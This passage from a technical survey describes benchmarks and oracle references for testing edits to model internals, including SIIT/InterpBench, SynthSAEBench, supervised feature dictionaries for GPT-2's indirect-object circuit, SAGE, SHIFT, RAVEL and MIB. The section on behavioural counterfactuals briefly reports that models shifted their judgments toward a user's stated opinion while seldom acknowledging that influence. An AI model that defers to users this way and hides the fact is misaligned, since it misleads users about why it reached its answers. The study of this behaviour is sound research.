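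Gupta and colleagues found that a network can satisfy this objective even when its leftover components affect the output, because the objective never intervenes on them. Suppose a network for the earlier program, which computes $3x$ and adds 2, has an aligned component holding $3x$ and two leftover components holding $x$ and $-x$. The network outputs the sum of all three plus 2. For $x = 4$, it correctly gives $12 + 4 - 4 + 2 = 14$. Replacing the aligned value with its value for $x = 1$ gives $3 + 4 - 4 + 2 = 5$, matching the program. But replacing the first leftover value with its value for $x = 1$ gives $12 + 1 - 4 + 2 = 11$, when the output should still be 14 because the program has no variable there. The network satisfies the IIT objective, but an oracle based on the program would be wrong about edits that change the leftover components.

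Their strict version, SIIT, adds a second loss. It patches a leftover component $U$ with its activation from the source and penalises any departure from the base input's correct answer, $y(b)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y(b),\; M_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

For each pair of inputs, SIIT updates the weights three times. The first update brings the transformer's response to an interchange intervention closer to the program's. The second, which uses the strictness loss, reduces the influence of a randomly chosen leftover component. The third improves the transformer's answer without an intervention. The strictness loss still lets leftover components add to the output, as long as each adds the same amount for every input in the task.

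### InterpBench and its checks

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to train all 86 InterpBench models. Of these, 85 are based on RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs from a few examples, and the other 59 came from an existing collection, TracrBench. The trained transformers for these programs have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some of the trained heads lie outside the circuit. The researchers paired each compiled head with a randomly chosen trained head in the same layer, and each compiled MLP with the trained MLP in the same layer. The remaining model, which identifies indirect objects, has six layers, and each step of its circuit corresponds to a whole layer.

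Gupta and colleagues tested this last model and 16 of the program-based ones. They had trained the 16 until every interchange intervention in the validation data gave the program's answer and no intervention on a leftover component changed the output. They then measured each component's effect, which is how often the output changes when the component's activation is replaced with its activation on another input. Outside the circuits, the median effect was zero in all 17 models and the largest was 0.09. Inside the circuits, every component had an effect of 1.00 in 11 models. The effects were smaller in the other six, and one circuit contained a component with an effect of 0.00, so outputs alone could not show whether an edit to that component was right.

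The result changed when the researchers set components to zero (zero ablation) instead of using activations from another input. In one model, the median component outside the circuit then changed 75% of the outputs, and at least one changed all of them. One likely reason is that the strictness loss allows components outside the circuit to add fixed amounts, which zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The circuits did pass when the researchers replaced single components with their averages. InterpBench is therefore a sound reference for edits that swap in activations from other inputs, but an edit that works by zeroing needs a different reference.

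Removing everything outside the circuit at once sharply lowered accuracy in some models, especially those that output a number. An answer from these models counts as correct only if it falls within a set tolerance of the original, so measured accuracy also depends on the tolerance chosen. For one such model, accuracy was 28.9% with a tolerance of 0.1 and 84.1% with a tolerance of 0.25.

Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic the SIIT models were by comparing them with transformers trained only to give the right answers. In the MLP they examined, the SIIT model's weights were distributed much like the ordinarily trained model's, but the compiled model's weights were not. They also ran a circuit-discovery algorithm on models of each type, ablated the components it rejected and recorded the accuracy. Across 11 randomly selected tasks, the SIIT models' accuracy tracked that of the ordinarily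 trained models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did. But the ordinarily trained models in both comparisons were small transformers trained on the same toy tasks, so these checks don't show whether SIIT models resemble language models.

SIIT models also have very small gradients (a measure of how sensitive the output is to small changes), possibly because training continued until the intervention scores were perfect. This could distort a comparison of editing methods, since a method that uses gradients to decide what to edit may do badly on InterpBench only because the gradients are so small.

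### Labels for each component

To derive an oracle edit, the tester has to know which variable a component holds, as well as that the component belongs to the circuit. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, added this information to InterpBench. Their dataset, AgenticInterpBench, covers 84 circuits with 163 labelled components (120 MLPs and 43 attention heads). It leaves out InterpBench's models for identifying indirect objects. Khan, Kohli and colleagues count two such models and Gupta and colleagues count one, but both give InterpBench a total of 86 models.

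For each component, Khan and colleagues used InterpBench's alignment to find the matching variable in the RASP program. They wrote a short description of what the component does and gave the component one of five tags. In the model that computes the share of x's, an MLP in the first layer has the tag "indicator" because it marks each x, and an attention head in the second layer has the tag "aggregator" because it averages the marks. The labels are mainly for grading explanations by AI agents, but someone testing edits could use them to find the component that holds $n$.

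InterpBench's circuits are very small, with an average of 1.94 components each and a maximum of 10. Choosing a component at random from a two-part circuit would be right half the time, so picking the right one is weak evidence that an editing method works. The labels also cover only whole components. SIIT trains a head or MLP to carry a variable, but it doesn't fix the direction in which the component stores it. If an edit changes only part of a component's output, InterpBench can show whether the final answer is right but not whether the edit moved the activation in the right direction. Tracr does fix the direction, but its models are less realistic. Gupta and colleagues suggest training with smaller parts of a component as future work.

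### Activations made from known directions

InterpBench's single-task models represent too few features to be much use for testing SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, took the opposite approach. They discarded the transformer and generated activations from a large dictionary of features, each with a known direction $d_i$ and a known strength $c_i$ on every sample:

$$a = b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i$$

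The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature's direction starts as a random vector of length 1, and a short optimisation then pushes the directions apart. They cannot all be at right angles, because there are far more of them than dimensions. On average, a feature's direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Researchers use the term "superposition" for this crowding.

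For each sample, the generator draws weakly correlated random numbers, one per feature, and activates the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds make some features much more common than others, in a pattern modelled on word frequencies, with target rates from 40% of samples down to 0.05%.

A hierarchy then switches some features off. It contains 128 trees, which cover 10,880 features in total. Each tree has a root feature and three further levels, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have at most one active child at a time. This mimics concepts such as "dog" and "bird", since an animal can be either one but not both. The generator raises the initial rates to make up for the features switched off at this stage.

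Finally, each active feature gets a random strength, with an average that falls from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. A typical activation contains 34 active features. The activations have an average length of 28, which matches the average in the tenth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

Because the features form a hierarchy, removing one can mean two different interventions, each with its own legitimate oracle. The first subtracts $c_i d_i$, which removes exactly what the feature contributed. If the feature is "dog" and its child "golden retriever" is also active, this leaves a golden retriever that is not a dog, a combination the generator never produces. The second reruns the generator with "dog" switched off, which removes both features and might let "bird" take their place.

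### What the ground-truth scores measure

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use two main scores to compare an SAE with the true features. For the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they match the SAE's latents one to one with true features so that the directions agree as well as possible overall, then average the absolute values of the pairs' cosines. For the F1 score, they treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. The score combines precision, the share of the latent's activations in which the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's activations in which the latent is also active.

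Both scores are relevant to editing, although neither measures an edit. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5, and a latent has the same strength but its direction has a cosine of only 0.8 with the true one. Subtracting the latent's contribution leaves the activation at a distance of $5\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.8} \approx 3.2$ from the oracle's. Without the edit the distance would be 5, so the edit reduces it by only 37%. Low precision means the edit will often act on samples that don't contain the feature, and low recall means it will often miss samples that do.

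The best type of SAE, the Matryoshka SAE, reached a maximum F1 score of about 0.88. This design trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information was available in the activations. The comparison favours the classifiers, since SAEs learn without labels. The SAEs were also chosen to be narrow, with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because SAEs for real language models probably have fewer latents than there are features to find. Even an ideal SAE of this width could provide separate controls for only a quarter of the features, and training rewards latents that blend several features.

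Good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether an SAE had found the true features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose the latent that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution and repeat the process on what remains, rather than computing all latent strengths at once. They gave the best reconstructions of any type tested but scored poorly on both MCC and F1.

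Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced this to superposition by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increases the overlap between features. As overlap grew, other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, but the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better even as their MCC and F1 scores fell. The researchers conclude that these SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between directions. If so, changing one of their latents could move the activation in a direction that helps with reconstruction but doesn't correspond to any single feature. Tests on an ordinary language model would not have shown this, because its true features are unknown and researchers can't control how much they overlap.

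The benchmark assumes that features are straight-line directions, as SAEs do, so it tests SAEs under favourable conditions. Failure is therefore more informative than success, because an SAE that succeeds here may still fail on features with a more complicated shape. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how many features or how much correlation to imitate, and that real networks may behave in ways nobody has thought to include.

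### Ablation when directions overlap

Synthetic activations have no later layers, so there is no next-token prediction to compare. A tester can compare the edited activation with the oracle's but cannot tell how much the difference would affect a model's predictions. To estimate this, the tester can assume a simple readout that measures each feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction.

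Ablation then has side effects even with the true directions. Suppose an activation contains feature 1 at strength 4 and feature 2 at strength 5, and their directions have a cosine of 0.3. The reader measures feature 1 as $4 + 0.3 \times 5 = 5.5$ and feature 2 as $5 + 0.3 \times 4 = 6.2$. The table compares two ways of removing feature 1.

| Activation | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 |
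|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| After subtracting feature 1's true contribution | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| After removing everything along feature 1's direction | 0.0 | 4.55 |

The oracle edit subtracts feature 1's true contribution. This lowers the reading of feature 2 by 1.2, although feature 2's contribution is unchanged, and leaves a reading of 1.5 for feature 1, although that feature is gone. Removing everything along feature 1's direction brings its reading to zero, but removes more than the oracle edit does because it also takes away part of feature 2's contribution. A tester who checked only whether feature 1's reading had fallen to zero would therefore prefer the wrong edit.

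Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, proved a general bound on the mismatch that overlap can cause. They compare an ideal output, which depends on the true strengths $z$, with a model's output, which depends on the readings. If the columns of the matrix $D$ are the feature directions, all of length 1, the readings are $Gz$, where $G = D^\top D$ contains the cosines between directions. A matrix $A$ turns strengths or readings into scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. When someone changes the strength of feature $j$ by $\delta$, the expected squared distance between the ideal output $Y$ and the model's output $\hat{Y}$ satisfies

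$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Y - \hat{Y}\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2 \Big( \mathbb{E}\,\|(G - I)z\|^2 + \delta^2 \sum_{k \ne j} (d_k \cdot d_j)^2 \Big)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. The first term in the brackets is interference present before the edit. The second is the spill-over from the edit itself, which grows with the square of the change and with the edited feature's overlaps. If all directions were at right angles, both terms would be zero. In ablation, $\delta$ equals minus the feature's strength.

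The theorem limits how large the mismatch can be but does not predict its size. In the example above, the squared errors in the two readings add up to 3.69 before the edit. Ablating feature 1 lowers the total to 2.25, because its interference with feature 2 disappears. Doubling feature 1 raises the total to 8.01. The bound is the same for both edits because $\delta^2$ is 16 in both. The researchers' own simulation, with 12 features in 8 dimensions, also produced mismatches well below the bound, though the mismatch was smaller when the features overlapped less.

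SynthSAEBench has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, so by the same calculation the sum of squared overlaps in the second term must average at least $16{,}384/768 - 1 = 20.3$, however the directions are arranged. Removing a feature of strength 5 then shifts the other readings by a root-mean-square average of about 0.18, and the closest neighbour's by about 0.75. Most of these shifts are small compared with typical strengths of 4 to 5, and a real layer might filter them out with a threshold. But there are more than 16,000 of them, and the bound assumes that the reader has no such filter.

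Miller, Draye and Schölkopf also tested whether reducing overlap helps in practice. They trained an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlapping directions, then fine-tuned the model with the SAE in place. In 3,960 tests, they replaced the latent for one first name in a maths problem with the latent for another. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one, while accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. Side effects, measured by the change in which latents were active across the whole answer, fell with the strongest penalty but rose with both weaker ones. None of these tests used an oracle, because they did not compare the edited activations with those from running the model on the same problem with the new name in the text.

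## Counterfactual runs and supervised features as the reference

A compiled model comes with a program that determines what each edit should do. For an ordinary language model, which has no such program, a patch from a counterfactual run can serve as the reference if someone can express the desired change as a change to the prompt.

### The ground-truth edit for indirect objects

Makelov and colleagues built a full test of this kind around GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. They described each prompt by three attributes, which were the indirect object, the subject (the repeated name) and the position (which of the two names comes first). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the indirect object is Mary, the subject is John, and Mary comes first. Their prompts used three templates, two for training and one for testing, with 216 names, 144 objects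 and 75 places. GPT-2 Small's top prediction was the right name on about 91% of the test prompts.

The oracle edit changes the indirect object from Mary to Mike by replacing $a(p)$, the activation on prompt $p$, with $a(p_{\text{IO}\leftarrow\text{Mike}})$, the activation on the same sentence with Mike in Mary's place. The researchers patch a whole group of attention heads with the same role at once to get a stronger effect than patching one would. They score other edits by edit accuracy, the share of cases in which the model predicts the same next token as after the oracle edit.

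The oracle's answer to the prompt can be wrong. Some heads in the circuit send the name movers a signal about which name position to avoid, which is the second in the sentence above. Suppose the oracle patches in the signal from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to". The name movers should then avoid the first name and copy "John", although "Mary" is still the correct completion. A good edit to the position attribute has to reproduce this mistake, so it would fail a test that rewarded only correct answers.

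Edit accuracy has two weaknesses. It considers only the top token, so an edit that gives "Mike" a probability of 0.35 counts as matching an oracle that gives it 0.90, as long as no other token is more likely. It can also be high when the edit does nothing. Makelov and colleagues found that for the subject attribute, an unedited model often agreed with the oracle edit on most prompts, which left little room to tell good edits from bad ones.

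### Supervised feature dictionaries

A patch needs a fresh run on a changed prompt for every edit. To find out how well a reusable edit could do, Makelov and colleagues computed a supervised feature dictionary, which has one vector for each value of each attribute. They average the activation over all training prompts with that value and subtract the overall average:

$$u_{\text{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p)=x\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\big]$$

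An activation should then be close to the overall average plus one feature for each attribute:

$$a(p) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\big] + u_{\text{IO}=\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{S}=\text{S}(p)} + u_{\text{Pos}=\text{Pos}(p)}$$

About 500 features cover all of the roughly 93,000 combinations of names and positions. To edit an attribute, one subtracts the feature for the old value and adds the feature for the new one:

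$$a_{\text{edited}} = a(p) - u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mike}}$$

For example, if one number in the activation averages 10 over all prompts, 13 over prompts with Mary as the indirect object and 8 over prompts with Mike, then the two features are $+3$ and $-2$, and changing Mary to Mike lowers the number by 5. On a prompt where the number is 14, the edit gives 9. If the model computes 9.4 when it is run on the same sentence with Mike, the edit misses the oracle by 0.4. The edit adds only the difference between the two features, so it keeps everything particular to the prompt, such as the effect of the place or the object.

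The supervised edit would equal the oracle exactly if each attribute contributed separately to the activation. To check this, the researchers tried a richer dictionary that gave each name different features depending on whether it came first or second. The simpler dictionary's reconstructions explained 91% to 100% of the variance in the richer dictionary's reconstructions, so names and positions seem to interact very little.

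Simple averages work here because the researchers varied the three attributes independently. If Mary had usually come first in the training prompts, the average for her name would have included part of the position feature, and editing the name would have changed the position too. For attributes that tend to occur together, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the features at once by least-squares regression.

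In the May 2024 version of their study, Makelov and colleagues report that supervised edits agreed with the oracle edit more than 80% of the time in every group of heads they tested. The supervised dictionary is therefore a useful benchmark for other editing methods, but it is not the oracle, because its edits can still disagree with the oracle edit on a fair number of prompts.

### Choosing which SAE latents to swap

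An SAE has no latent labelled "the indirect object is Mary". Several latents may share that job, each in different contexts, so it would be unfair to demand a single one. Makelov and colleagues instead ask how close an SAE edit can get to the oracle by changing at most $k$ latents. Let $a$ be the original activation, with active latents $S$ at strengths $f_i$, and $a'$ the oracle's activation, with active latents $T$ at strengths $f'_i$. The best edit removes a set $R$ and adds a set $A$ so as to solve

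$$\min_{R \subset S,\; A \subset T,\; |R \cup A| \le k} \Big\| a - \sum_{i \in R} f_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} f'_i d_i - a' \Big\|$$

Choosing which active latents to remove is NP-hard in general, because the subset-sum problem reduces to it. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target, and choosing latents would be equivalent to it if every active latent pointed in the same direction. No method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, so the researchers use a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time instead of comparing every combination.

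The hardness matters less for small edits. With 25 active latents in each activation, there are 50 candidates and only 1,225 pairs, which a computer could check one by one. But there are about 16 million sets of six, and the search has to be repeated for every head and prompt.

The number of latents is not enough to show that an edit is precise. Imagine an SAE with a separate latent for each of the 93,000 combinations of attributes. Swapping one latent for another would match the oracle, but only by replacing the entire description of the prompt, so the SAE would not have separated the attributes at all. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues give each active latent a weight, its share of the reconstruction $\hat{a}$:

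$$w_i = \frac{f_i d_i \cdot (\hat{a} - b)}{\|\hat{a} - b\|^2}$$

The weights add up to 1, so an edit that removes a total weight near 1 overwrites nearly everything the SAE represents. A precise edit removes about as much weight as the corresponding supervised edit.

### When SAEs match supervised features

The first results were poor. Makelov and colleagues trained one set of SAEs only on prompts for this task and another on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. With the task SAEs, changing two to six latents was enough to edit the position attribute and, to a small extent, the indirect object. With the general SAEs, it often took changes to 32 or more latents to have a clear effect, and some of those edits came close to overwriting the whole reconstruction. As a control, the researchers trained task SAEs with latent directions fixed at random values. These did much worse than the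 ordinary task SAEs but about as well as the general ones.

Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, then reported that better SAEs could perform on par with supervised features. Makelov compared newer SAE designs and chose among the trained SAEs with editing in mind. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, and top-k SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents. Both generally beat the original design. Makelov also describes the top-k SAEs more cautiously, as almost matching supervised features in edit quality.

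The final version of the original study reaches a similar conclusion. Makelov and colleagues limited SAE edits to two latents to match supervised edits, which remove one feature and add another. They also allowed the top-k SAEs only three active latents per activation. Gated and especially top-k SAEs were competitive with supervised features. These SAEs did best when the search could use any active latents, and less well when it had to pick latents whose activity tracked the attribute.

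A smaller experiment used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. Swapping as few as two latents gave the same prediction as the oracle edit 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no edit, which closed 84% of the gap to full agreement.

These results are weaker evidence of oracle parity than they may seem. The SAE search uses the oracle's activation to decide which latents to change and how strongly, whereas the supervised edit uses averages from the training prompts. The search shows that the dictionary contains latents that can be combined into a good edit, but an engineer who already had the oracle's activation could patch it in directly. An edit can also match the supervised features without matching the oracle. Two edits that each agree with the oracle on 80% of prompts could agree with each other on as few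 as 60%.

The SAEs that matched supervised features had also trained on prompts for the same task. Makelov and colleagues tested more broadly trained top-k SAEs on a four-layer language model of children's stories. Each prompt introduces a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ends with "really loved both". Patching in the activation from a story with a different animal made the model rank the new animal first among six candidates 77.1% of the time. The supervised edit did so 73% of the time, and the model still ranked the right sport first 82.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% before the edit. Edits using SAEs trained on the full collection of stories couldn't reproduce the supervised edit's full effect, even when they changed eight latents.

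The way SAEs divide up what they learn may partly explain this. One name mover, the first head in layer 10, holds both names in its queries, the vectors that determine where it attends. Removing either name's contribution changes the output by a similar amount, but the indirect object's features are slightly larger. Over a wide range of training settings, the SAEs often learned a latent for nearly every indirect object but never for more than 22 subjects. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the indirect object's features, more latents for subjects appeared. The SAEs also split the position attribute, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. A two-latent edit is unlikely to work if the dictionary lacks the attribute or spreads it over many latents.

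### SAGE and larger models

Applying this test to a new task takes a lot of work, because someone has to know which heads carry each attribute and then train an SAE for every place that will be edited. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for those places and reduced the number of SAEs needed.

Their method estimates how much each connection between attention heads matters for an attribute. It takes two prompts that differ only in that attribute and records the activation $e$ that passes along the connection in each run. The effect of patching that connection on a measure $L$, such as the difference between two names' scores, is approximately

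$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{changed}} - e_{\text{original}}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla L_{\text{original}} + \nabla L_{\text{changed}}\big)$$

A few passes through the model give the gradients $\nabla L$ for every connection, which avoids patching each one separately. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the estimates over 250 pairs of prompts, selected the strongest connections and ablated them to check their importance.

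SAGE also avoids training an SAE for each head. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, the running vector that passes through the layers, so an SAE trained on the residual stream should have latents for any head's contribution that matters. SAGE selects the active latents that align best with the head's output and finds the combination that reproduces it most closely.

On the indirect object task, supervised edits in GPT-2 Small succeeded more than 90% of the time at the places SAGE found. They succeeded more than 80% of the time on a new task in which GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B had to continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Edits with general-purpose SAEs succeeded much less often. In GPT-2 Small, changing 16 latents failed to edit the subject or the order of the names. In Gemma-2-2B, changing 16 latents raised the success rate from zero to between 40% and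 50% in the group of connections where edits had the clearest effect. With two changes, an SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded 25% of the time, and one with about 16,000 succeeded about 5% of the time.

SAGE therefore shows that the earlier failure of general SAEs extends to larger models, which is consistent with Makelov's success with task SAEs. An edit can fail because the SAE lacks the right latents or because the method reconstructs a head's output badly from the residual stream, and SAGE's scores combine these two errors. Venhoff and colleagues point out that their results for GPT-2 Small resemble those of Makelov and colleagues, who trained a separate SAE for each location. This suggests that reconstruction is not the main problem.

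The automatic search can also choose places where editing has an odd effect. When Venhoff and colleagues edited the subject at one group of connections, the model predicted a general word such as "the" instead of either name. They suggest that the edit weakened the signal to avoid the subject instead of replacing it with a signal about another name.

### SHIFT and the oracle classifier

Some changes have no convenient second prompt. Suppose a classifier decides whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse, but relies on the person's gender. The edit should stop it from using gender at all, not make it treat a woman as a man. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested such an edit against an oracle model, a classifier trained on data in which gender does not predict profession.

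The training set deliberately contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by using either profession or gender. The experiment used two linear classifiers, one trained on the activations of Pythia-70M and the other on those of Gemma-2-2B. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The editing method, SHIFT, first finds the SAE latents that most affect the classifier's output (67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma). A person inspected text that activated each latent, and judged 55 of Pythia's and 43 of Gemma's irrelevant to profession. SHIFT sets those latents to zero. In an optional last step, the researchers retrain the linear classifier on the original, biased data, using activations from the edited model. The oracle classifier instead trains on the correct profession labels of the balanced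 data, which SHIFT never uses.

The table gives accuracy on balanced data, in per cent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier handles worst.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
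|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Ablation alone removed most of the reliance on gender, but it also damaged Gemma's ability to recognise professions. Gemma's recovery score for profession accuracy was 0.30, compared with 0.86 for Pythia. After retraining, both scores were 1.00. The classifier could no longer learn to use gender from the biased data, because the edit had removed most of the gender information from the activations.

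The choice of latents mattered, since ablating the same number of random latents did almost nothing. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced labels to find the latents most responsible for the reliance on gender, and ablated the same number of those. This gave worst-group accuracies of 62.9% for Pythia and 56.7% for Gemma, so choosing latents by human judgement worked better on one model and slightly worse on the other. When they used the balanced labels to choose neurons instead, worst-group accuracy was only 41.5% for Pythia and 5.6% for Gemma.

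Equal accuracy does not show that the edited classifier and the oracle make the same decisions. For Pythia, the retrained classifier is wrong on 6.9% of biographies and the oracle on 7.0%, so if they make entirely different mistakes, they disagree on 13.9%. Balancing the data removes only the link between gender and profession, so the oracle may still rely on any other misleading clue in the balanced biographies. SHIFT has since inspired two automated scores for SAEs, SCR and TPP, which replace the human judge.

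### Scoring against a predicted answer

Some edits should change one property of an entity and leave the others alone, and there may be no real prompt that shows the correct result. Suppose an edit is meant to make the model place Paris in Asia without changing the language it associates with the city. Patching in the whole activation for Tokyo would change both the continent and the language, and no Asian city is otherwise just like Paris. Benchmarks for such cases score an edit against the answer it should produce, rather than against the output of a patched run.

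RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, works this way, applying interchange interventions to only the features that supposedly hold one attribute of an entity. In the Paris example, the edited model should answer "Asia" when asked about the continent and "French" when asked about the language. RAVEL's Disentangle score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the others. An edit that copies everything about Tokyo would fail to preserve the other attributes, and an edit that does nothing would fail to change the target.

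The causal-variable track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, applies the idea to variables in an explicit algorithm. For example, one multiple-choice question has the options "A. red" and "B. blue", where blue is correct, and a second has the options "C. green" and "D. yellow", where green is correct. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the correct option and then reads off its letter. If an edit to the model's run on the first question replaces only the position with its value from the second, the model should answer "A", the letter of the first option in the original question. An edit that copied the final answer would give "C". MIB counts how often the edited model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

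Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found that distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best on this track. It uses the predicted answers to learn which directions in the activations hold a variable. SAE latents did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. This fits the results from SAGE, where supervised features also beat general-purpose SAEs.

A predicted answer is easier to score than a patched run, but it depends more on human assumptions. RAVEL's standard requires Paris to keep its language when an edit moves it to Asia. This is a reasonable test of whether two attributes are separate, but it doesn't show what the model would have output if it had learned that Paris was in Asia. The same problem arose with the Champ de Mars. RAVEL also edits only the residual stream at the entity's last token. Venhoff and colleagues point out that this could miss information spread over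 several tokens or layers.

### Learning to reproduce a change of prompt

The tests so far concern a single word or a classifier's decision. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of reference to whole chains of reasoning. The models read accounts of personal conflicts and judged whether the author was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5% and that of Gemma-4-E4B-it from 76.2% to 72.6%. The models seldom acknowledged the suggestion. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found 113 acknowledgements by DeepSeek and four by Gemma.

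Two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance, so comparing newly generated responses would mix the suggestion's effect with random variation. Im and colleagues therefore feed the model the same response after each version of the prompt and record the next-token probabilities at every position. The two runs differ only in the suggestion, and the probabilities under the other prompt serve as the oracle.

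The edit comes from a small network inserted halfway through the model. At each position, this edit module reads the activation $h$ and adds a correction $F(h)$ to it. Training teaches it to reproduce the effect of adding the suggestion or taking it away. Success is measured by KL recovery:

$$\text{KL recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{oracle}} \,\|\, P_{\text{edited}})}{\text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{oracle}} \,\|\, P_{\text{unedited}})}$$

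A score of 1 means perfect agreement, zero means the edit is no better than doing nothing, and a negative score means it is worse. Unlike the recovery score based on a single probability, KL recovery cannot exceed 1, so an edit that overshoots scores below 1. Im and colleagues compute the divergence only over the most likely tokens under either prompt, plus the token that comes next in the response. At 90% of positions, these tokens hold at least about 99.3% of the probability.

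On test data in DeepSeek, the module trained to reproduce the other run's output probabilities recovered 47.8% of the suggestion's effect, while a module trained to reproduce its activations recovered only 20.4%. In Gemma, the module trained on activations had a negative score, even though it matched the target activations more closely than the module trained on outputs did. One possible reason is that the suggestion's words appear in only one prompt, so later layers can attend to them in only one run, regardless of any change to the activations that both runs share.

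This result casts doubt on choosing SAE latents by how close editing them brings the activation to the oracle's, as the greedy search for indirect objects does, because those latents may not bring the output closest. Makelov and colleagues call their objective a heuristic and mention matching the oracle's output as a natural alternative, so their SAEs might do better with a different search.

A recovery of 47.8% is well short of parity, and it applies to one suggestion on one kind of question. Im and colleagues use the module mainly to find where the suggestion has its effect. Its most important corrections often fell on the final question and on filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. To check this in the original model, they patched in activations from the other run at those tokens. Patching both sets of tokens recovered 16.2% of the effect in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, and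 the patches consistently recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patches to the same number of random tokens.

### What a patch moves, and what it leaves behind

A patch transfers everything at the chosen place that differs between the two runs, including differences nobody intended. Replacing Mary with Mike changes both the name and the gender it suggests. Makelov and colleagues found many latents related to gender in one of the heads of their circuit, so this is a practical concern. An edit that changed the name but not the gender would differ from the oracle, though it might be what the engineer wanted. Using several counterfactual prompts helps identify the cause of a mismatch. If the edit agrees with the oracle when Mary becomes Anna but not when Mary becomes Mike, gender is a likely reason.

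The patch also leaves the rest of the original run in place. After a patch to the position signal, the model still has the original names in their original order, which conflict with the patched signal. Its output can then differ from what it would produce on either prompt. In the experiment on suggestions, replacing all the activations at the question and filler tokens recovered less than 20% of the prompt's effect. An engineer who wants the model to behave as if the prompt had been different should therefore compare the edit with the full run on the other prompt. Patching only part of an activation can also produce the right output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

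The main risk with supervised features is the choice of attributes. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from earlier research on the circuit, so any mistake in that research could carry over into the benchmark. They also tried describing each prompt by its first, second and third names. These contain the same information as the indirect object, the subject and the position, but the resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly. A sum of separate features for the three names can't express which of the first two is repeated, because that depends on comparing them with the third.

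An SAE might look excellent next to a dictionary of supervised features only because the dictionary is bad. Researchers who use supervised features as a benchmark should therefore first report how often the supervised edits agree with the patch. They should also report both the SAE's agreement with the patch and its score relative to the supervised features.

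## Retrained models as the reference for unlearning

A patch from another prompt gives a reference for one run of a model, but an edit to the weights affects every later run, so its reference has to be a whole model. Researchers have developed this kind of reference most in machine unlearning, where a company might need to remove someone's personal data after a deletion request, or a publisher's books after a lawsuit.

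The oracle for unlearning is a model trained only on the retain set $R$, which is the training data without the forget set. It is correct by construction because the forget set cannot have influenced it.

### Forgetting and failing to answer

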